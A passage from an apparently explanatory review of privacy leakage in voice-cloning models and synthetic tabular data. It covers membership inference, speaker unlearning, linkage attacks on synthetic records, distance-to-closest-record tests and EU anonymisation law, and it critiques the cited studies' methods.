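Cai and colleagues conclude that an auditor with fewer than ten public recordings can reliably tell whether a model was fine-tuned on someone's voice. That seems too confident when the recordings come from a different source than the training data. The auditor would need control speakers with similar clips. If the original model is public, the auditor could also run the same clips through it and compare how much fine-tuning raised the podcaster's score and the control speakers' scores.

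The 1% false positive rate doesn't measure how often the attack would wrongly identify someone as a training speaker. Each model had fewer than 50 non-member speakers, too few to measure a 1% rate per person, so the rate must count sets of clips, many of them from the same people.

Another weakness is that Cai and colleagues drew test clips afresh from the members' recordings, apparently without excluding those used in training. If half of the 50 speakers were members, the training set held about half of the members' VCTK recordings and about 80% of their dialect recordings, so a test with three clips would nearly always include at least one from the training data. The larger overlap for the dialects might partly explain why the attack did better on them, although Cai and colleagues suggest that more distinctive accents leave clearer traces. The podcaster's case would probably be harder if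 the company had only recorded her reading sentences, because her episodes would not be in the training data.

### Where the leakage sits

In CosyVoice2, a language model turns text into a sequence of audio codes, and an acoustic decoder turns the codes into sound. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned only the decoder, the speaker-level attack worked almost as well as before. When they fine-tuned only the language model, the AUC fell to 0.728. XTTS-v2 fits this pattern, since its fine-tuning leaves the acoustic decoder unchanged and it was the least exposed of the three models.

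An attack on single recordings showed the reverse. The auditor has the exact recording and has the model recite it ten times. Software stretches and compresses each output until its sounds line up with the original, then compares the two in short steps. A small neural network classifies the similarities. To train that network, the auditor must know which public model the developer started from and fine-tune a copy of it on other people's speech.

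For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, this attack had an AUC of 0.896 and found 28.1% of the training recordings at a false positive rate of 1%. Most of the leakage came from the language model, which learns timing and intonation. The attack also worked when the recordings left out of training came from people whose other recordings were included, so it doesn't rely only on recognizing the speaker's voice. It was less accurate on recordings with more silence, with an AUC of 0.943 for those with less than 20% silence and 0.748 for those with more than 60%.

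The overlap between test clips and training clips is somewhat less worrying because the two signals come from different parts of the model. If the speaker-level attack mainly recognized memorized recordings, it should have depended on the language model too.

### Can a developer suppress the signal?

Cai and colleagues tried several defenses. The table also includes a briefly trained model for comparison. The experiments mainly use CosyVoice2 and VCTK. TPR is the share of members found at a false positive rate of 1%.

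| Setting | Speaker AUC | Speaker TPR | Recording AUC | Recording TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal fine-tuning (50,000 steps) | 0.980 | 85.3% | 0.896 | 28.1% |
| Only 2,500 steps | 0.789 | 18.8% | 0.692 | 3.9% |
| Early stopping | 0.900 | 54.3% | 0.748 | 3.6% |
| Audible noise added to the reference clip | 0.923 | 55.9% | 0.808 | 12.6% |
| Reference clip cut to 20% of its length | 0.695 | 2.4% | 0.657 | 6.5% |
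| Differentially private training, ε = 10 | 0.543 | 1.5% | 0.534 | 0.6% |
| Differentially private training, ε = 4 | 0.533 | 0.8% | 0.518 | 1.0% |
| Guessing | 0.5 | 1% | 0.5 | 1% |

Early stopping protects individual recordings much better than speakers, because the model learns a voice early and the details of a recording later. Cutting the reference clip to a fifth of its length also works fairly well, but it would make the imitation worse for customers who want a good one.

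Only differentially private training, which limits how much any one unit of data can change the model, brought both attacks down to chance. Developers can't yet rely on this result, for two reasons. First, Cai and colleagues warn that privacy usually reduces speech quality but report no measure of it for the two private models. This matters because a model that had barely learned from its fine-tuning data would also pass the test. Second, they don't say whether ε applies to a recording or to a speaker. The usual training method, which they cite, protects one training example at a time. If ε applies to a recording, the guarantee for a speaker with many recordings is far weaker than ε = 4 suggests, and the good speaker-level result shows only that this particular attack failed.

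### From fifty speakers to a real product

The company in the example trained its model on many times more recordings than any model in this experiment used. A model trained on a larger set may learn less about each person, as happened in Webster and colleagues' experiments with faces. Cai and colleagues also did not test whether the attack can detect the data used in pretraining, the much larger first stage of training.

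Two studies on removing speakers from voice models suggest that models don't, on average, imitate their pretraining speakers more closely than other people, though neither set out to test this. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) measured how closely the unmodified F5-TTS imitates ten speakers from its pretraining collection and ten from another collection. The average similarity was 0.657 for the training speakers and 0.668 for the others. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with StyleTTS2 and found 0.88 for fifteen training speakers and 0.90 for fifteen others. Pretraining may still leave a trace, since differences between the groups could hide an effect as small as the one Cai and colleagues exploited, but raw similarity won't reveal it.

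The auditor has to give the model a clip of the podcaster's voice, and the score measures only how well the model copies it. A high score compared with suitable controls is evidence, though not necessarily proof, that the company used her recordings. It doesn't show that any voice in the company's catalogue resembles hers. If the company sells only fixed voices and accepts no reference clips, outsiders can't run the test.

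### The speaker behind a converted voice

Voice conversion, which makes a source speaker sound like a target speaker, can also leave traces of the source speaker in its output, because the output started as that person's speech. Wellington, Liu and Yamagishi (2025) give the example of a synthetic voice for a patient with a speech disability in *Quantifying Source Speaker Leakage in One-to-One Voice Conversion*. A text-to-speech system is trained on a healthy donor's recordings, and voice conversion then makes the synthetic speech sound like the patient. If traces of the donor's voice remain, the patient's device can reveal the donor's identity.

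Their system takes the words and the pitch from the source recording and the speaker embedding from the target. To measure leakage, they compare three sets of cosine similarities:

- B: the target's real speech and the source's real speech
- R: the converted speech and the source's real speech
- G: the converted speech and the target's real speech

They measure the difference between two sets by the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least effort needed to reshape one histogram into the other, and define leakage as

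L = EMD(B, G) / EMD(R, G)

If L is about 1, the converted speech is no closer to the source than the target's real voice is. L grows as the converted speech's similarity to the source approaches its similarity to the target.

Wellington and colleagues used British speakers from SPEECON, a collection of everyday recordings made for voice-controlled devices, and VCTK, a collection of read speech recorded in good conditions. The target was always a man from southern England, and the source differed from him in at most one respect. In SPEECON, L was 6.53 when the source was a woman, 3.03 for a Scottish accent, 2.72 for a speaker aged 50 to 56, and about 2 for a recording made in a car. It was 1.10 when the source matched the target in every respect and 0.77 for a Midlands accent. In VCTK, the highest value was 1.17, again when the source was a woman.

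Much of the high figure of 6.53 may come from poor conversion. In VCTK, EMD(B, G) was 0.69 for the woman, so the converted voice was far more like the target than the source had been. In SPEECON it was 0.15, so the conversion had moved the voice much less toward the target. Wellington and colleagues note that conversion between genders produces more distortion, which could raise L without revealing anything about the source.

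Each result also depends on a single conversion system and on one source speaker representing a group of 2 to 38 people. The recognizer was the one the conversion system uses, which favors the attacker. L is a ratio, so it doesn't give the probability that someone would identify a donor.

Zhang and colleagues measured linkability of up to 17.5% on converted speech in VoxTubeS, so converting contributors' recordings into other voices before training does not necessarily prevent the recordings from being linked to them. The recording conditions in SPEECON raise another problem, because background noise can carry over into the converted speech and help someone recognize where a recording came from.

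### How far do invented voices lie from real ones?

For a catalogue voice that imitates nobody, the natural measurement is its distance from the nearest contributor. Stanton and colleagues proposed such a test along with TacoSpawn, their 2021 system for drawing new voices from a distribution fitted to real speakers. They define the distance between two voices as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and compare two medians:

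- s2s: the distance from a training speaker to the nearest other training speaker
- g2s: the distance from a generated voice to the nearest training speaker

If g2s is clearly smaller than s2s, the generated voices are too close to real people. Scaled Overlap applies the same idea to faces. Stanton and colleagues synthesized the training speakers' voices with the same model before comparing them, much as the attacker in the VoicePrivacy Challenge disguises the enrollment recordings.

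The two medians were almost identical on all three of their datasets. Both were 0.41 with 1,230 audiobook readers and 0.24 with 1,100 speakers. With 1,468 speakers, s2s was 0.17 and g2s was 0.18. When they fitted the distribution to half of the speakers, it described the other half equally well, so the distribution itself had not memorized individuals.

However, a median can't show whether a few voices are copies. If one generated voice in ten were an exact copy of a contributor's, the median would move only to about the 44th percentile of the remaining voices. A company selling 100 voices could therefore include ten copies of its contributors' voices and still report a reassuring g2s.

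Results from human listeners were less reassuring. In *VoxGenesis*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) trained TacoSpawn themselves and compared it with their own system. For each generated voice, software retrieved the three most similar clips from the training data, and 20 people rated how likely it was that the voice and the clips came from the same person, from 0 (unlikely) to 1 (very likely). TacoSpawn's voices scored 0.59, the four versions of VoxGenesis scored between 0.28 and 0.38, and real speech scored 0.22.

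Lin and colleagues infer that TacoSpawn relies more on memorizing its training speakers. That is possible, but they also describe its voices as more neutral in tone, and a neutral voice may resemble many people, as an average face does. The result still matters for the podcaster, because listeners could mistake such a voice for hers however the resemblance arose.

Later papers have often interpreted such distances leniently. *PromptSpeaker* (2023) creates voices from written descriptions. Its 20 test voices were farther from the nearest training speaker than two samples of the same speaker are from each other, but closer than two neighboring training speakers are. The paper treats this as a sign that the voices are probably new. By the standard of Stanton and colleagues, it is a mild warning, because the generated voices were closer to real speakers than real speakers were to each other.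 *VoiceLens* (2023) uses the same distances and adds an estimate of how many generated voices are clearly distinct from one another. That estimate measures variety, but a model that copied many different training speakers would also produce varied voices.

Murata, Miyazaki and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenvoice Synthesis based on Model Editing for Speaker Generation*, fine-tuned a separate copy of a speech model for each of only ten VCTK speakers and recorded how its parameters changed. They then broke these changes down into basic directions and mixed the directions in random proportions to make 100 new voices. The cosine similarity between a new voice and the nearest of the ten real speakers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. Murata and colleagues present this as evidence of diversity, but without scores for other real speakers, it could equally be evidence of copying. As *Analyzing and Improving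 Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (2025) points out, the range of similarity scores differs from one recognizer to the next, so raw scores mean little without reference scores. Murata and colleagues could easily have obtained reference scores by comparing VCTK's 99 other speakers with the same ten.

Mixing a few people guarantees some resemblance. *Interpolating Speaker Identities in Embedding Space for Data Expansion* (2025) describes a method that makes "virtual" speakers by interpolating between the embeddings of real ones, partly to reduce privacy risks. If two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine similarity c, the point halfway between them has a similarity to each of

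√((1 + c) / 2)

Two unrelated voices with c = 0.1 therefore produce a virtual speaker with a similarity of 0.74 to each. An equal mixture of ten people with unrelated embeddings would have a similarity of about 0.32 to each. The synthesized speech won't reproduce the mixed embedding exactly, but a developer who mixes voices should still mix many.

Recent systems create voices on demand, so there is no fixed set of voices to check in advance. *TTSonic* can generate several different voices from the same description, and any of them could closely resemble a real speaker's. *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (2026) trained on speech from films and similar material to get livelier voices. Many people can recognize film actors by ear, and recordings of them are easy to find, so a close match to an actor would be easier to notice than a match to a volunteer who read sentences aloud. A developer could compare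 every new voice with the training speakers before releasing it, using a similarity limit based on how alike different real people's voices are.

### Removing a speaker

If the podcaster asks the company to take her out of the model, deleting her recordings and retraining would remove her from the training data. The model could still imitate her, because it can imitate people whose recordings it wasn't trained on. Researchers working on "speaker unlearning" therefore usually try to make the model produce some other voice when it is given a clip of a particular person.

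Lee and colleagues do this without retraining, in a method called TruS. They run clips of 30 other speakers through F5-TTS and average the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The difference between this average and the activations for the person who opted out gives a direction S, scaled to length 1, that represents what is distinctive about that person. During generation, TruS changes the activations X to

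X − α (X · S) S

in the layers and steps where the person differs most from the average. With α = 1, this removes the component along S. Lee and colleagues use 1.2, which slightly reverses it.

The similarity between the output and the reference clip fell from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers from the training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten speakers outside it. Two retraining methods from *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) did worse overall in this comparison. One cut the similarity to 0.106 but also ruined the imitation of everyone else, and the other reached 0.510 after 430 hours of training on two GPUs.

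Without scores for strangers, it is hard to tell whether speech scoring 0.477 still sounds like the person. On a set of emotional recordings, the unmodified model scored only 0.217, far below the "suppressed" value on the other recordings. TruS works only while the operator controls the model, because anyone who can download it can leave the protection out. The operator also has to keep a voice embedding of everyone who opts out so that it can recognize them.

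Lertpetchpun and colleagues fine-tuned StyleTTS2 so that, when given a reference clip of a person on the "forget" list, it produces the voice of another speaker chosen at random. In one version, they also penalized any output that stayed close to a forgotten speaker's voice. They used AUC for a new purpose, to measure how well similarity scores separate forgotten speakers from everyone else, so 1 means complete suppression and 0.5 means none.

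When the model was made to forget one speaker, the best scores were 0.95 for a person in the training data and 0.99 for a stranger. For fifteen speakers, the best scores were 0.77 and 0.81. Strangers were easier to suppress with all four variants of the method, for both one speaker and fifteen, which suggests that training leaves a stronger representation of a person. The evidence from the single speakers is weaker because it compares only two people, and the unmodified model already imitated the chosen stranger slightly less well than the other speakers. The variant that scored 0.99 also badly damaged the speech, reducing listening quality for the forgotten speaker from 4.35 to 2.29 on a 1-to-5 scale, as estimated by software.

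Suppressing a forgotten speaker's voice too strongly also creates a privacy risk. A perfect filter that replaces the forgotten speaker's clip with somebody else's gave a similarity of 0.63 for the single training speaker. The strongest method lowered it to 0.48, so the output resembled her less than a random stranger does. An attacker could use that difference to find out who had asked to be forgotten.

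With 100 forgotten speakers, the best AUC was 0.64, and most variants barely separated the two groups. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also checked whether the output for one forgotten speaker resembled any other person on the list. The highest similarity averaged 0.91 with fifteen people and was between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100, above the recognizer's default threshold of 0.86. They conclude that worst-case leakage is unsolved.

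This measurement doesn't establish that conclusion, though it may be right. The perfect filter had the same scores of 0.91 and 0.94, even though its output comes from speakers who aren't on the list. The more people an output is compared with, the closer the nearest one will be, as with the phantom leakage in face datasets. Another of the paper's experiments confirms that the threshold is too low for such a search. An automatic filter was supposed to replace only clips that matched one speaker at 0.86 or more, but it replaced so many that the average imitation of everyone else fell to the level of random substitution. To show real leakage at this scale, a tester would have to find outputs that come closer to the forgotten speakers than the perfect filter's outputs do.

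## How are synthetic records of people tested for linkage?

Linkage was a problem for tables of personal data long before generated voices were convincing. In the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency that insured state employees shared a table of their hospital visits with researchers. The agency had deleted the names but kept each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid 20 dollars for the voter roll of the city of Cambridge, which listed the same three facts beside each voter's name. The state's governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge. Six people on the roll had his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney could therefore find his hospital records by matching exact values in the two tables, without a recognizer.

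Sweeney's remedy, k-anonymity, requires every combination of identifying values to appear in at least k rows. Data holders achieve this by making values coarser, for example by replacing a birth date with a decade. But they can be wrong about which columns identify people. In *CVPL*, Khvatov and Neyman (2026) tested 10,000 simulated marketing records and found that tables could meet the standard and still be easy to link. About 60% of the risk they detected came from patterns of behavior outside the columns that k-anonymity protects.

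Synthetic tables may solve the problem more thoroughly. A generator learns how the columns relate to one another and then draws new rows. If it has learned general patterns and hasn't memorized individual patients, no published row belongs to a patient, so there is no patient's row to match against a voter roll.

### Anonymeter's three attacks

In *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data*, Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2022) presented Anonymeter, an open-source program that attacks a synthetic table and counts the successes. The simulated attacker has the whole synthetic table but no access to the generator. The program's three attacks correspond to the three risks that European regulators named in 2014:

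- In the singling-out attack, the attacker looks for rare values in the synthetic table and guesses that they are rare in the original too. A guess might be that the original contains exactly one 65-year-old man in ZIP code 30305.
- In the linkability attack, the attacker has two sets of facts about the same people, doesn't know which facts belong together, and uses the synthetic table to join them.
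- In the inference attack, the attacker knows some facts about a person, finds the synthetic row that fits them best, and reads the missing fact from that row.

Anonymeter also makes random guesses for comparison. If an attack does no better than these, the program warns the user to discard the result, because a failed attack is not evidence of safety. Giomi and colleagues used CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables, on US census data, Texas hospital records and a smaller table called Adult. The linkability attack beat random guessing in only 68 to 82% of the settings they tried, depending on the table.

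### Linking five people

A small invented example shows how the linkability attack works. A clinic trains a generator on five patients and publishes five synthetic rows:

| Synthetic row | Age | District | Visits per year | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | North | 2 | 127 |
| 2 | 45 | South | 1 | 120 |
| 3 | 55 | North | 4 | 137 |
| 4 | 66 | South | 5 | 149 |
| 5 | 77 | North | 9 | 165 |

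The attacker has one list with the patients' ages and districts and another with their visits and blood pressure. For each entry in either list, the attacker finds the nearest synthetic row, using only the columns in that list. Anonymeter measures nearness with the Gower distance, to which a numeric column contributes the difference between the two values divided by the column's range, and a categorical column contributes 0 if the values agree and 1 if they don't. The attack on a patient succeeds if both of the patient's entries have the same nearest synthetic row.

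| Patient | Age, district | Nearest row | Visits, blood pressure | Nearest row | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 34, North | 1 | 1, 118 | 2 | No |
| Ben | 47, South | 2 | 3, 135 | 3 | No |
| Carla | 52, North | 3 | 2, 128 | 1 | No |
| David | 68, South | 4 | 6, 150 | 4 | Yes |
| Eva | 79, North | 5 | 9, 162 | 5 | Yes |

The attack succeeds for two of the five patients, or 40%. Picking rows at random would succeed one time in five.

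The score leaves out the false links. Row 1 joins Ana's age and district to Carla's visits and blood pressure, and rows 2 and 3 also join the wrong people. An attacker who followed all five links would be wrong three times and couldn't tell which three. Anonymeter can search the ten nearest rows instead of the single nearest, which makes success easier but creates more false links. Khvatov and Neyman distinguish finding a plausible link from finding the right one. In their simulated data, a classic record-matching method linked 93% of records, but only 13% of its links were correct.

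### Subtracting what the population gives away

Eva's link may have nothing to do with her own record. Old people tend to visit the clinic more often, so a good generator will produce old patients with many visits, and another woman of Eva's age with nine visits would lead to row 5 as well. To measure this effect, Giomi and colleagues set a control group aside before training and ran the same attack on it. The corrected risk is

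R = (attack rate − control rate) / (1 − control rate)

If the attack links 300 of 2,000 people in the training data (15%) and 200 of 2,000 people in the control group (10%), the risk is (0.15 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 5.6%. With samples of this size, the plausible range from random variation alone is roughly 3 to 8%.

The division makes sense if the generator has completely leaked a share R of the training records and reveals no more about the other people in the training data than about people outside it. The attack then always succeeds for the leaked share and succeeds at the control rate for the rest, so the attack rate is R + (1 − R) × control rate. Solving for R gives the formula.

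The correction becomes unstable when the control rate is high. Francis (2025) points out in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* that a control rate of 99% and an attack rate of 99.9% give a risk of 0.9, although the two rates differ by less than one percentage point. Giomi and colleagues avoided this by discarding runs with a control rate above 90%.

The control group must also contain only people who are absent from the training data. If the clinic's table had one row per visit and the tester split the rows at random, many people in the control group would be patients whose other visits were in the training data. The attack would do well on them too, and the corrected risk would come out too low. Anonymeter assumes one row per person, so a tester with repeated records has to split them by person first.

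Francis also criticizes the averages behind such scores. A real attacker can act on only the most confident guesses, so Francis ranked an inference attack's guesses by confidence. He also replaced the control group with a standard prediction model trained on the original data without the target, since an attack does no harm if anyone with good general statistics could do as well. He tested this on nine tables in which he had swapped 20% of the values between rows. Over a quarter of the 8,883 attacks were rated safe by the older method but risky by his. He chose the cutoffs for "safe" and "risky" himself and acknowledges that there is no evidence from real attacks to base them on.

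### Is the linkability attack worth running?

Giomi and colleagues found low linkability risk on all three tables, which they took as support for the common intuition that synthetic data breaks the one-to-one links between records and people. But the risk may have been low because the attack is weak. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) tested the attack on "synthetic" tables that they had deliberately filled with real training records. When these tables contained every training record, the measured risk was 99% on the Texas hospital data but only 64% on Adult and 63% on the census data. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues suggest that a person is hard to link when many others share the same values in one half of the columns, even if the table includes the person's exact row.

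The attack also assumes an unusual situation, in which the attacker has two tables about the same people with no useful column in common and the synthetic table covers the columns of both. If the two tables both had birth date and ZIP code columns, the attacker could join them directly, as Sweeney did, without the synthetic table.

Some researchers also think that linkability isn't a separate risk. Francis argues that identifying someone's record does harm only because it reveals facts the attacker didn't know, so a test of attribute inference already covers that harm. The same argument applies to joining two halves of a record. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues mention a classification by Gillian Raab and colleagues that omits linkability for a similar reason. It classifies risks by what a release discloses, which can only be someone's identity or one of their attributes.

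The linkability attack still seems worth running. Anonymeter's inference attack guesses one column at a time, and the tester has to decide which columns count as secret, whereas a correct link reveals everything the other table holds about a person. Giomi and colleagues also note that linkage is a stronger breach than membership inference, since linking a person to records in a dataset shows that the person is in it, but knowing that someone is in the dataset doesn't show which records are theirs. Some organizations, such as a pharmacy chain and an insurer, hold separate tables about the same people. The attack also takes little effort, but a low score should be treated as weak evidence that the data is safe unless the tester has first planted some real records in the synthetic table and checked that the score rises.

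### When every synthetic row has a source

CTGAN draws its rows from a model of the whole table, so nobody can say which person a row came from. Some other methods make each synthetic row from one person, so a tester can check the links directly. In *Neighborhood Watch*, Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026) attacked three such methods. One of them, Avatar, is the basis of a commercial product used by hospitals and government agencies, and its developers advertised it as having no risk of re-identification.

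Avatar takes a real person, the seed, and finds the k most similar people. It then averages their records, using partly random weights, and publishes the result as the seed's "avatar". A larger k blends more people's records and should protect them better.

An attacker who links each avatar to the most similar real person will often be wrong, because avatars vary more around some people than others. Suppose P has a blood pressure of 150 and unusual values elsewhere, so P's neighbors differ a lot and P's avatars vary around 150 with a standard deviation of 10. Q has a blood pressure of 158 and very similar neighbors, so Q's avatars vary around 158 with a standard deviation of only 1. An avatar with a value of 155 is closer to Q, but it is three standard deviations from Q's value and only half a standard deviation from P's. If both sets of avatars follow bell curves, the avatar is about eight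 times more likely to be P's.

Lautraite and colleagues built their attack on this idea:

1. Run Avatar 200 times on the original table, which gives 200 possible avatars for each person.
2. Fit a multivariate bell curve to each person's avatars.
3. For each published avatar, find the real people closest to it and calculate how likely each one's curve is to produce it.
4. Link the avatar to the most likely person. The lead over the second most likely person shows how confident the attacker can be.

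The tests used records of breast tumor patients, records of participants in an HIV drug trial, and a larger table of California housing that contains no people. With Avatar's default of k = 10, the attack linked 10% of avatars to the right seed for the tumor data, 29% for the HIV trial and 21% for the housing data. Linking each avatar to the nearest record got 0.5%, 4% and 6%. For the HIV trial, 54% of the tenth of links in which the attacker was most confident were correct.

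Even with k = 100, some links remained:

| Table | Records | Correct links, k = 100 | Chance | Times chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumors | 449 | 1.07% | about 1 in 450 | 5 |
| HIV trial | 2,139 | 3.53% | about 1 in 2,000 | 71 |
| California housing | 20,640 | 4.06% | about 1 in 20,000 | 812 |

The last column makes the housing result look far worse than the others, mainly because a guess is less likely to be right in a larger table. The number of people exposed is easier to interpret. Guessing would correctly link about one patient in each medical table, while the attack linked about 5 in the tumor table and about 76 in the HIV trial.

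Raising k also makes the data less useful. Lautraite and colleagues trained a program to tell benign from malignant tumors. It was right 98% of the time when trained on real records, 88% when trained on avatars made at k = 10, and 78% at k = 20.

The attacker in this experiment has the entire original table, which Lautraite and colleagues admit is hardly realistic. They designed the test as a benchmark, and someone who already has all the records learns little from linking them. In a more realistic version, the attacker has only the published avatars and one person's real record, and tries to find that person's avatar. At k = 10, this worked for 17% of the people tested in the HIV trial and 2.6% of the tumor patients.

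But this attacker knows the person's full record and is told that the person took part. The attack would also pick an avatar for someone who wasn't in the trial, so the link doesn't prove participation. A separate membership inference attack tested for participation. At a false positive rate of 10% and k = 10, it found roughly five to seven times as many Avatar participants as guessing would. Participation in the trial reveals that a person has HIV, so the second attack may be the more harmful one.

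### Distance to the closest record

Many developers use a much simpler test based on the distance to the closest record (DCR), which is the distance from a synthetic row to the most similar real row. A DCR of zero means an exact copy. The nearest neighbor distance ratio divides the DCR by the distance to the second most similar real row. *FEST* (Niu, Huertas Celdran and colleagues, 2025) notes that many studies of synthetic tables rely mainly on these two numbers.

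DCR is popular partly because it is easy to understand and requires no assumptions about an attacker. It is also fast. In the comparison by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, DCR took about 7 seconds on the Adult table, while the inference attack took 163 seconds.

The simplest form of distance to closest record (DCR) averages the distances, which can hide exact copies. If 990 synthetic rows are at a distance of 0.20 from the nearest real row and ten are exact copies of patients' rows, the average falls only to 0.198. A small distance can also occur without copying. In a table with few columns, many people have identical rows, so a generator can match a real person by coincidence, as it can with faces.

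A better version of the distance to closest record (DCR) test compares synthetic rows with real people who were not in the training data. The tester measures how close real records in one half of the original table come to records in the other half, then counts how many synthetic rows come closer to a real person than 98% of those records do. This version did well in tests by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues. Its score rose from about 0 to 1 as they added real records to the synthetic table, and to about 0.5 when they overtrained a generator until it memorized its data. Its results also correlated strongly with those of the attacks. The researchers conclude that developers might reasonably prefer such statistical measures for their speed and stability. Several of them work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data, but the results seem plausible, since DCR is designed to detect copied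 rows and their experiments produced copied rows.

Synthetic data can leak information about people without copying their records, so distance to closest record (DCR) can miss the leak. Lautraite and colleagues cite *The DCR Delusion* (2025), by Zexi Yao and others, among the work showing that attacks can succeed on synthetic data that distance measures rate as safe. They found the same problem with Avatar, whose developers measure privacy by how often the avatar closest to a person is somebody else's. For the HIV trial, this was 87% of the time at k = 10, but the likelihood attack still linked 29% of avatars correctly.

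The gap was largest at k = 2, which researchers have used to publish data on patients with multiple sclerosis. With k = 2, each avatar lies on the straight line between two real people, possibly far from both. But if several avatars lie along one line and several along another, the point where the lines cross is probably a real person's record. Lautraite and colleagues used this to reconstruct 122 of the 449 tumor records, and 80% of the records they proposed were correct. Avatar's distance measures had shown no significant risk. On the other two tables, only about 5% of the proposed records were correct.

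A poor DCR is therefore good evidence of copying, while a good DCR says little about an attacker who knows how the generator works.

### Tables compared with voices and faces

Synthetic tables are relatively easy to test. Testers can set aside a control group, and Giomi and colleagues found that withholding a few thousand records from training did not make the synthetic data less useful. Testers can also rerun many generators quickly. Lautraite and colleagues ran each of their attacks, including the 200 simulated releases, in under an hour on a laptop, whereas retraining a voice model even a few times takes a lot of computation. Table columns also have fixed meanings, so testers can compare rows without a recognizer and check exactly which facts an attacker would learn.

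Voices and faces are also easier to test than tables. Recognizers learn which differences matter for identity from many recordings or photographs of the same people, but no equivalent exists for a table of ages and blood pressures. Two strangers can have identical rows in a table, so even an exact match may not identify anyone. A close match between long recordings is much stronger evidence. Testers can also collect and average more recordings of one person, but a table often has only one row per person.

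Some of the same differences also help attackers. To link a medical record, they first need correct facts about the patient, which may be hard to get, whereas they can get a recording of the podcaster just by downloading an episode.

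## When does the law treat data, outputs or models as anonymous?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. If the company's synthetic voices are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't restrict how the company uses them. Otherwise, the company needs a legal basis for each use, and the speakers have rights over the voices.

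### Two questions

National data protection authorities coordinate their reading of the GDPR through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Its most detailed account of the test for anonymity is a draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under this test, information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody has identified the person it relates to and nobody could.

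Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A recording of the podcaster is about her by content. A car's service record relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to check the mechanic's productivity. Taxi location data collected to plan better routes relates to the drivers if it also shows when they take breaks.

Identifying a person means distinguishing them from others in some context, so that someone could treat them differently. It doesn't require a name. In one of the EDPB's examples, a street camera shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog, so that description identifies them.

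The law considers only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. Under EU case law, a means is excluded if the likelihood of identification is insignificant in practice, because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate time, cost and labor, or is illegal. The EDPB interprets these exceptions narrowly. A business partner that can't carry out an attack could hire someone who can, and a legal ban doesn't exclude a means if there is evidence that people ignore the ban. A contractual ban is weaker still and can only supplement technical protection.

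The podcaster's nameless recordings clearly fail this test, because anyone with one of her episodes and a recognizer could match them to her. The advertisement is a harder case. If its voice resembles hers because the model learned from her, there is a good argument that it relates to her by content. If the resemblance is a coincidence, the content comes from other people. The advertisement could still affect her if listeners think she endorses the product, but it is unclear whether that would be enough for it to relate to her.

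### Anonymous for one holder, personal for another

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each carried a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could trace the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on it in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but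 that regulation defines personal data as the GDPR does, and courts interpret the two definitions in the same way.

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court's press release, explains that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it, so the comments related to the people who wrote them. But if coding really prevents a recipient from identifying anyone, the data is not personal for that recipient, even though it remains personal for whoever holds the key. This did not excuse the SRB from telling commenters about the recipient. That duty applies when an organization collects the data, so it depends on whether the SRB could identify the commenters, and it could.

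The Court did not decide whether the comments were anonymous for Deloitte. It sent the case back to a lower court, and the parties had it withdrawn before that court could apply the ruling (LaCasse, *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*).

Suppose the voice company sends its recordings to an independent laboratory under code numbers. The codes do little to hide who the speakers are, because the laboratory can match their voices. If the company sends only each speaker's average pitch, the data may be anonymous for the laboratory but not for the company, which still has to tell its speakers about the laboratory. If the laboratory only carries out the company's instructions, the EDPB judges the data from the company's position, so the data is personal for both.

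The EDPB adds that if a holder is reasonably likely to transfer data to someone who may well be able to identify the people in it, the data becomes personal for the holder too. A developer that publishes a dataset therefore can't treat it as anonymous just because the developer itself can't identify anyone in it.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws proposed in November 2025, would alter this. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data* (Chiara, 2026) describes it as an attempt to codify recent case law, particularly *SRB*, in the definition of personal data. Part of the proposal does that by providing that information is not personal for an entity that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. But the proposal also provides that information doesn't become personal for an entity merely because a later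 recipient could identify the person. That conflicts with the EDPB's rule on passing data on, so it would do more than codify the law as the EDPB understands it. The proposal will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Even then, it would probably make little difference to the podcaster's recordings, because the company can match her voice as easily as anyone else can.

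### Three criteria, in 2014 and 2026

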